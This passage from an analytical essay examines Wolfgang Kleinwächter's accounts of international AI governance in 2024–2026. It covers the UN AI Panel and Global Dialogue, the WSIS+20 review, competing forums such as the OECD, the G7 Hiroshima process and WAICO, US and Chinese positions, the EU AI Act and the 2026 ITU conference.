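The Compact also carried forward the work of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres set up in 2023. Kleinwächter summarises this by writing that the Compact integrated the group's recommendations. It did include the two that matter most to him, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but it did not create the AI office within the UN or the global fund to help poorer countries that the group also proposed.

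Kleinwächter leaves out two General Assembly resolutions, both adopted without a vote, from his May 2026 history of the UN and AI. The United States proposed one on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development in March 2024, and China proposed one on helping countries build their AI capacity that July. He mentions the Chinese resolution briefly in his DENIC report for the second quarter of 2026.

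These resolutions would have helped his case, because each power accepted the other's text at a time when they agreed on little else about technology. But neither resolution is binding, and both are mainly promises of help to developing countries, which put neither power at a disadvantage against the other.

### The AI Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. The Panel reports once a year, and governments and others then discuss its findings at the Dialogue.

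More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 seats. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026) notes that Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, directs AI research at the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Another member, Maximilian Nickel, works for Meta. Seven members come from Africa. The chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

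Kleinwächter compares the Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both assess research and leave policy to governments. However, the IPCC's members are governments, whose delegates approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This takes years, and governments then find it awkward to deny what their own delegates accepted. The AI Panel's 40 experts can write much faster, which suits a technology that changes within months, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike.

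The Panel met in person for the first time in Madrid in April and published its first report on 1 July. The 50-page report covers seven areas, including research, the economy, security, human rights and governance. Its main warning is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time evidence about AI arrives, the chance to act may have passed. This was already a central point of the AI Safety Report, which another group under Bengio had published in February for the AI summit series. The UN report brings the same warning to governments that had no part in the earlier report and that may trust a panel the General Assembly appointed. A second report should follow in April 2027.

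Global Partners Digital describes the Dialogue as a forum for discussion. The chairs write summaries that feed into other UN processes. The ITU, UNESCO, the UN's technology office and the Secretary-General's office share the secretariat. Public interest was high, and the organisers received 368 requests to speak and more than 1,500 written contributions for the first round of online consultations. In May Kleinwächter thought the process "could become a success story", though he worried about American opposition and competing forums.

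His figures also point to a problem he doesn't discuss. Giving 368 people three minutes each would take more than 18 hours, and somebody has to read 1,500 submissions and decide which to reflect. A process this open can leave contributors with no idea what became of their work. The São Paulo guidelines ask organisers to account for the contributions they receive, and the Dialogue would be a good place to try this.

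The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants looked for common ground on testing, risks and standards, especially where children are concerned. Many wanted humans to keep the final decision in policing, health care, employment and military uses. They also discussed monopolies and the needs of developing countries, and called for a "dialogue of dialogues" to connect the many forums on AI. Guterres argued that people trust aviation and medicine because governments hold the makers to account. In his DENIC report, Kleinwächter lists these demands and topics but no agreement, and he gives no verdict of his own.

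Raman Jit Singh Chima, global programme director of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, gave a keynote on 7 July at the plenary on the "dialogue of dialogues". In the speech, which APC (2026) published, Chima thanked the organisers for providing "this space". The keynote gave civil society a prominent place in the governments' high-level segment, a part of the programme that diplomats often keep for themselves. The title of APC's account of that week in Geneva, *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026), suggests that the network was making demands more than offering praise.

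The Dialogue did reasonably well, then, on who was allowed to speak. It is harder to tell whether anyone listened, because governments did not have to respond to Chima or the Panel. The next Dialogue is planned for New York in early May 2027. The General Assembly will review the Compact that autumn and decide what happens to the Dialogue and the Panel.

### WSIS+20 and the permanent IGF

The twenty-year review of WSIS was a new test of Kleinwächter's theory about zero-sum politics. Governments adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025, after negotiations that nearly collapsed several times. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, they objected to 55 of its 127 paragraphs. The United States rejected references to gender, climate and the UN's development goals, Russia and Iran opposed language on human rights, and Argentina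 objected to passages on disinformation and hate speech. Two further drafts failed in the final week.

The president of the General Assembly saved the text overnight with a procedural compromise. Governments with serious objections could state them before the adoption if they did not ask for a vote. Consensus therefore meant that no government blocked the document, though many disagreed with parts of it.

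The governments made the IGF permanent, so they no longer have to renew its mandate. They also repeated the Tunis definition and set the next review for 2035. They left the IGF's funding unresolved and asked the Secretary-General for a proposal. On AI, they mostly referred to the Compact and its two new bodies.

Kleinwächter called this "the lowest level at which governments could meet" and thought the chairs had been wise not to aim higher. He still wrote in his CircleID outlook for 2026 that the review had "lit some candles of hope". The two judgments are compatible because governments added very little but kept, in a hostile climate, what they had agreed in friendlier times. One should expect about the same from the AI Dialogue.

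His claim that the review strengthened the multistakeholder approach is less convincing. He counts 51 references to the approach or to stakeholders, compared with 22 in the Tunis Agenda. But he also reports that governments excluded everyone else from the final negotiations, including an official "sounding board" of non-governmental representatives, who could not sit at the table even as silent observers.

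Some outsiders had influence anyway. When the United States signalled that it would probably demand a vote, several large American technology companies wrote to the State Department in support of the IGF. The government backed down, and Kleinwächter credits the letter. If he is right, a private letter from rich companies had more influence than the body that was supposed to represent all the groups. Writing such a letter is a form of participation, but civil society groups can't count on it having the same effect for them.

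### Would liaisons help the AI Panel?

A permanent IGF and an annual AI Dialogue will partly overlap. As a small remedy, Kleinwächter proposes that the Panel exchange liaisons with the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which plans the IGF. A liaison belongs to one body and attends the meetings of another to carry information between the two. ICANN's board has long had liaisons who may speak but not vote.

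Early in 2026 a MAG working group had already suggested liaisons with UN bodies and with talks on cybersecurity, trade and human rights. In his statement of 23 April, Kleinwächter applied this idea to AI, proposing that the MAG and the Panel each informally nominate one person. He feared that without such contacts separate communities would repeat each other's work.

A month later he took the proposal to EuroDIG, the European counterpart of the IGF, in Brussels. Digital Watch's *EuroDIG 2026 discusses implementation challenges after WSIS+20 review* (2026) reports that he argued there for closer coordination between the IGF and the Panel. The session's closing messages, EuroDIG's *WSIS+20 Review Outcomes and the Path to Implementation* (2026), specifically call for liaisons, but wrongly credit WSIS+20 with establishing the Panel. They don't specify whether the liaisons would vote. Kleinwächter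 described them as "non-voting" in his DENIC report.

The MAG met in Nairobi from 24 to 26 June and, according to that report, postponed the proposal. The official summary from the IGF (2026) mentions a new policy network on AI but not liaisons with the Panel. Kleinwächter doesn't mention them either in his account of the MAG's four meetings in July and August. The postponement is the last recorded step for the proposal, which has support in Europe and no visible opponents.

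Liaisons would only partly make up for the shortage of Internet governance experts on the Panel. A good liaison could tell the Panel when network operators have already dealt with a question for twenty years, such as how to report security flaws, and could suggest whom to ask. But the 40 members choose what to assess and write the report. One non-voting liaison can't supply the missing expertise across seven subject areas, and MAG members are mostly good at organising discussions, which is a different skill from reviewing research. If the gap damages the Panel's work, inviting Internet specialists to draft or review the relevant chapters would help more.

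The two communities already have some contact. The IGF policy network on AI sent comments to the High-Level Advisory Body in March 2024, to the consultation on the Panel and Dialogue in January 2025, and to the Dialogue's own consultation in May 2026. But a written comment can be overlooked among 1,500 others, while a liaison can answer questions in person. Advice from the Panel to the MAG may be even more useful. Kleinwächter admits that the MAG is as short of AI specialists as the Panel is of Internet specialists, and a Panel member could warn the MAG when a proposed session rests on outdated ideas of what AI can do.

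Liaisons would cost almost nothing, which is the best argument for trying them. The IGF meets in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, and the Panel's next report is due four months later. If the MAG waits much longer, the General Assembly will review the Panel before a liaison has had time to influence any of its reports.

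## Competing AI forums and the rivalry between the United States and China

Governments discuss AI in many more places than the two bodies that liaisons would connect. In his DENIC report for the second quarter of 2026, Kleinwächter calls this fragmentation, meaning that the forums have few links with one another and that nobody is sure who is responsible for what or which rules should apply nationally, regionally and worldwide. A government worried about the testing of AI models could raise the issue at the UN, the OECD or the next AI summit without knowing which of them will matter.

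Kleinwächter earlier wrote about the fragmentation of the Internet itself. His CircleID author page lists a 2020 essay on "Internet bifurcation", written after the US State Department launched a "Clean Network" initiative to remove Chinese companies from digital supply chains. China responded a month later with its own data security initiative. Kleinwächter asked whether the dispute would fragment the open Internet, and he returned to the question after Russia invaded Ukraine.

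If the Internet splits, people on one side may be unable to reach a website on the other. An AI model can still work everywhere when AI governance fragments, but its maker faces different rules in different places, or none. Either kind of fragmentation can happen without the other, but the rivalry between the United States and China makes both more likely, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

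### The seven platforms

In mid-2026 Kleinwächter counted seven platforms for discussing AI. The table gives the main weakness he sees in each, with WAICO's entry updated from his later DENIC report.

| Platform | Who takes part | Legal force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's Global Partnership on AI | 47 members, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia | None | Many developing countries think the West dominates it |
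| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments and AI developers | Voluntary code of conduct | Some developers feel no duty to report |
| AI summit series | Governments and companies that the host invites | Non-binding declarations | Its projects stalled after the US refusal in Paris |
| UN AI Panel and Global Dialogue | UN member states, experts and other groups | None | The United States opposes them |
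| Initiatives of the Global South | India, Gulf states, the African Union | National plans and non-binding declarations | Slow and uneven progress in Africa |
| WAICO | 38 governments by the end of August 2026 | Founding treaty | No role for anyone except governments |
| Papal encyclical | The Catholic Church | None for governments | Uncertain influence |

In 2019 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles for AI, covering inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The G20 leaders backed them the same year. Kleinwächter credits the non-binding principles with a key role in several later texts, including the EU's AI Act. The Global Partnership followed in 2020 with 15 members and has since tripled in size, but many African governments still fear "digital neo-colonialism". The OECD replies that its tools are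 open to everyone.

Japan launched the Hiroshima process in 2023, when it chaired the G7. Ministers agreed on eleven guidelines under which developers should manage risks, disclose what their systems can do and report incidents. The OECD manages the annual reports, which Kleinwächter considers useful. He also cites the Brookings Institution's criticism that developers can ignore a voluntary code, and careless companies are the most likely to do so.

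The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when British prime minister Rishi Sunak brought together governments and the heads of AI companies. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's opportunities and risks. In Seoul the following year, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. Paris hosted the summit in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and Geneva and Abu Dhabi will host the next two.

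The "Global South" includes governments with very different needs. Saudi Arabia invested more than $10 billion in AI in 2025. Africa produced about one per cent of the world's AI research that year, and half of its 170 data centres are in Egypt, South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African participants discussed "leapfrogging", which means skipping a generation of technology by investing in education and data centres. Smart Africa, the alliance behind the disputed plan for African Internet addresses, has also set up a 15-member Africa AI Council. Sixteen governments, mainly from the Gulf region, adopted their own AI principles in Kuwait in February 2026, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* (2026).

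The encyclical is the strangest item on the list, and it is a stretch to call it a platform because it doesn't bring people together for discussion. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, presented on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV called for binding democratic rules and insisted that machines must never decide on life and death. Governments and campaigners can quote the encyclical, which may help them in Catholic countries.

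Kleinwächter says the seven forums have had little connection with one another, but his own account suggests that those started by Western governments are fairly well connected, and that the gap is between them and the rest. The OECD runs the reporting system for the G7. When the Global Partnership's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, they referred to the Hiroshima process and welcomed the results of the AI summit, but did not mention the UN's work or the African and Chinese proposals. A few countries could help to bridge this gap. Brazil, for example, belongs to the Global Partnership and signed the WAICO treaty.

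Seven forums may not be too many. Governments that cannot agree on everything can still make progress in smaller groups, and the OECD principles show that a good text can spread beyond the group that wrote it. The burden falls mainly on small countries, which already struggle to staff such meetings. Having many forums also lets governments avoid difficult questions by saying that another forum is dealing with them.

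### Binding rules in Europe

None of the seven platforms has produced rules that AI companies everywhere must obey. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* concludes that "nothing binding governs AI globally" and notes that the UN Security Council has held three formal meetings on AI and adopted nothing. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has a wide membership behind it but carries political, not legal, force.

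The strongest legal texts come from Europe. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Kleinwächter calls it the first international treaty on AI, though it binds only the countries that ratify it.

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, applies directly to companies that offer AI systems in the EU's 27 member states. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and they must label deepfakes. The EU has postponed the part on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, so Kleinwächter overstates when he writes in his DENIC report for summer 2026 that the Act has come fully into force.

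### The American turn

Under President Joe Biden, the United States helped build several of these forums. In December 2024 its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, which Kleinwächter describes in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2025* (2025). Blinken said AI could help with 80 per cent of the UN's development goals but could also make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace. He presented the network of AI safety institutes as part of the answer.

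Two months later, the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Vice President J.D. Vance criticised the EU's AI Act there and opposed restrictions on American companies. In July 2025 the White House published an action plan that aimed for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council, saying "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control". In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN AI Panel, which 117 countries supported.

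The United States still takes part in some international work on AI. It signed the New Delhi declaration, which leaves out the UN's work on AI. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026 it also signed a document calling for open-source AI, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* (2026). Kleinwächter argues in his 2026 outlook on CircleID that the Trump administration joins international projects only as far as they serve American interests, and treats its G7 partners mainly as a market. Kratsios wants American AI to become the "global gold standard", and in New Delhi he announced a programme to export it. If that works, other countries will end up with common standards anyway, through the American products they buy.

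Kleinwächter quotes the American objections but spends little time on the reasons for them, some of which are good. Kratsios argued that progress depends on the freedom of citizens and the independence of nations, and that "bureaucratic management" won't produce it. A world regulator would have to write rules before anyone knew which ones worked, and a bad rule would be hard to change once nearly 200 governments had agreed on it. If countries try different rules, everyone can compare the results. A regulator with real power would also give a share of that power to governments that use AI to watch their own citizens.

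There is also an economic argument. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). If he is right about the size of the benefits, needless delay would be very expensive for Americans and for people in other countries.

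These are arguments against a world regulator, but the UN has not created one. A government can oppose central control and still accept an annual report from the Panel. American officials might reply that advisory bodies tend to acquire powers over time. The IGF is a counterexample, since it has met for twenty years and still cannot negotiate anything.

National freedom also does not protect a country from a dangerous model released elsewhere. For this reason, some of the people who build these systems want their government to cooperate more. In July 2026, according to DENIC, 1,384 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They warned that capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Microsoft, Google and Meta have also shown interest in the UN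 Panel and Dialogue.

Trump's position shifted in the autumn of 2026, but mostly on domestic policy. In the September speech, he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared AI safety advocates' warnings to those about climate change (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Earlier that day, Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them.

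Less than two weeks later, Trump announced a federal task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which DENIC's *Internet Governance* page lists among its October topics. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He now talks about AI's risks more than he did, but he has not moved towards the UN.

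### China's two tracks

China's public position is nearly the opposite. Its ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI "is not a cake for a small group of people". The Chinese government wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and it offers developing countries help under a Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Kleinwächter considers this strategy more cooperative than the American one, but he has no doubt that China wants to lead, and he writes that both countries ultimately rely on their own strength.

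China also has its own organisation, WAICO. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, founded it by signing a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. No Western state has joined. The members say they will follow the principles of the UN Charter and help poorer countries build independent AI infrastructure. Some commentators see WAICO as China's reply to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains with 25 member states.

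The UN could host general discussion while WAICO provides practical help. Guterres seemed to want to secure this division of work. Speaking at the AI conference in Shanghai that followed WAICO's founding, he said that every nation needed a seat at the table and that the Global Dialogue was that table. But WAICO has its headquarters in China, and governments that receive computing equipment or training through it may become reluctant to oppose China at the UN.

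They still have sensible reasons to join. The Biden administration planned to mobilise $800 million for AI development in Africa, half of it from private investors, while Trump's action plan gives the continent no particular role. American companies keep investing there, but a government that wants public help with AI now has more reason to ask China. It may not always use that help well. Kleinwächter notes that many authoritarian African states are especially interested in Chinese surveillance software.

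WAICO is awkward for Kleinwächter because it promises the practical help that developing countries have asked for in many forums, but only governments run it.

### Europe's shrinking influence

For years the EU's rules gave it more influence on technology than its own companies could have. Foreign firms wanted European customers and often found it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels Effect". In January 2026 Kleinwächter wrote that the effect "will not work anymore as in the past".

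His reasons are that Trump has threatened to retaliate if the EU punishes American technology companies, and that the EU has begun to loosen some of its own rules, including parts of the AI Act. The simplified rules that took effect in July 2026 and the delay for high-risk systems fit his view.

Yet Kleinwächter also observes that China still borrows European approaches to regulation, but without the human rights safeguards. An American company offering a chatbot in Germany still has to follow the AI Act. The Act's real test will come when the European Commission first tries to impose a large fine on an American AI developer, and other companies will notice if it backs down.

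### How the annual forecasts turned out

Kleinwächter has published an outlook for Internet governance nearly every January since 2013. Some of his forecasts are almost impossible to get wrong. For 2019, for example, he described three steps to "Cyber-Heaven", three steps to "Cyber-Hell" and a middle way with a few small successes and a few small disasters.

The outlook for 2025 is easier to check. Kleinwächter predicted that AI would be the year's "top issue", which is vague but seems fair. He also expected the UN to settle the arrangements for its Panel and Dialogue by the summer, and it did so that August. On autonomous weapons, he described a plan to prepare for a treaty in 2026. By that November, governments had only agreed to start drafting an instrument.

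In his boldest forecast for 2026, Kleinwächter wrote that the AI bubble would "probably" burst that year. By early December it had not, and investment in AI was still growing. He added that a crash would not stop new AI services, just as the dot-com crash did not stop the Internet. He may well be right about that, but without a crash nobody has been able to test it.

He was more accurate about the New Delhi summit. In January he reported "considerable scepticism" that it would get beyond "nice words" and bring practical progress for the Global South. According to his DENIC report for February, 90 governments signed a very general declaration with seven non-binding principles. The organisers also presented eleven more concrete documents, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a plan for a network of scientific institutions, but the participants did not adopt these by consensus.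 The sceptics were right about the declaration, but the eleven documents may still lead to practical progress.

Kleinwächter did not foresee what WAICO would become. In January he thought it could be either an international organisation with both governmental and non-governmental members or a non-governmental body controlled by the Chinese party leadership. At the end of June he still called it a proposal for a "non-governmental" organisation. Two weeks later it was an ordinary intergovernmental body, founded by treaty. His decades of studying new kinds of institution may have made him too quick to expect another one.

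### The ITU conference in Doha

Kleinwächter also asked in January whether some governments would try again, at the ITU's conference in Doha that November, to take control of domain names and Internet addresses. Russia had already suggested asking every ITU member whether a private corporation should manage them. The ITU holds this conference every four years to set its priorities, and AI was on the agenda too.

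The Trump administration arrived with a plan to limit the ITU's work on AI. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, described the plan in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* a week before the opening. The American delegation wanted to rewrite Resolution 214, the ITU's main resolution on AI, to use the term "super intelligence" and to prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The United States had helped to propose that resolution in 2022. The other five proposals to change it, including a joint one from China, India and Vietnam, were more modest.

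Governments also submitted the kind of Internet proposals that Kleinwächter had expected. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, these covered the ITU's role in domain name security and Internet identifiers, and some governments wanted to reopen the ITU's telecommunications treaty. The Internet Society, a non-profit that defends the multistakeholder model, opposed new treaty talks because governments had split badly over the Internet at the last talks in 2012.

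The conference ended on 27 November. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the final documents. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that member states reached consensus on priorities for AI, network resilience, connectivity and space communications. The AI priorities include standards for security and for making systems work together. Such technical work would fit either the old Resolution 214 or the American version, so it doesn't show whether the United States got its ban.

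The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how delegates had settled the disputes over the Internet either. The ITU posted the provisional texts the same day, but only authorised users could open them, so a civil society group without access could not check what governments had agreed.
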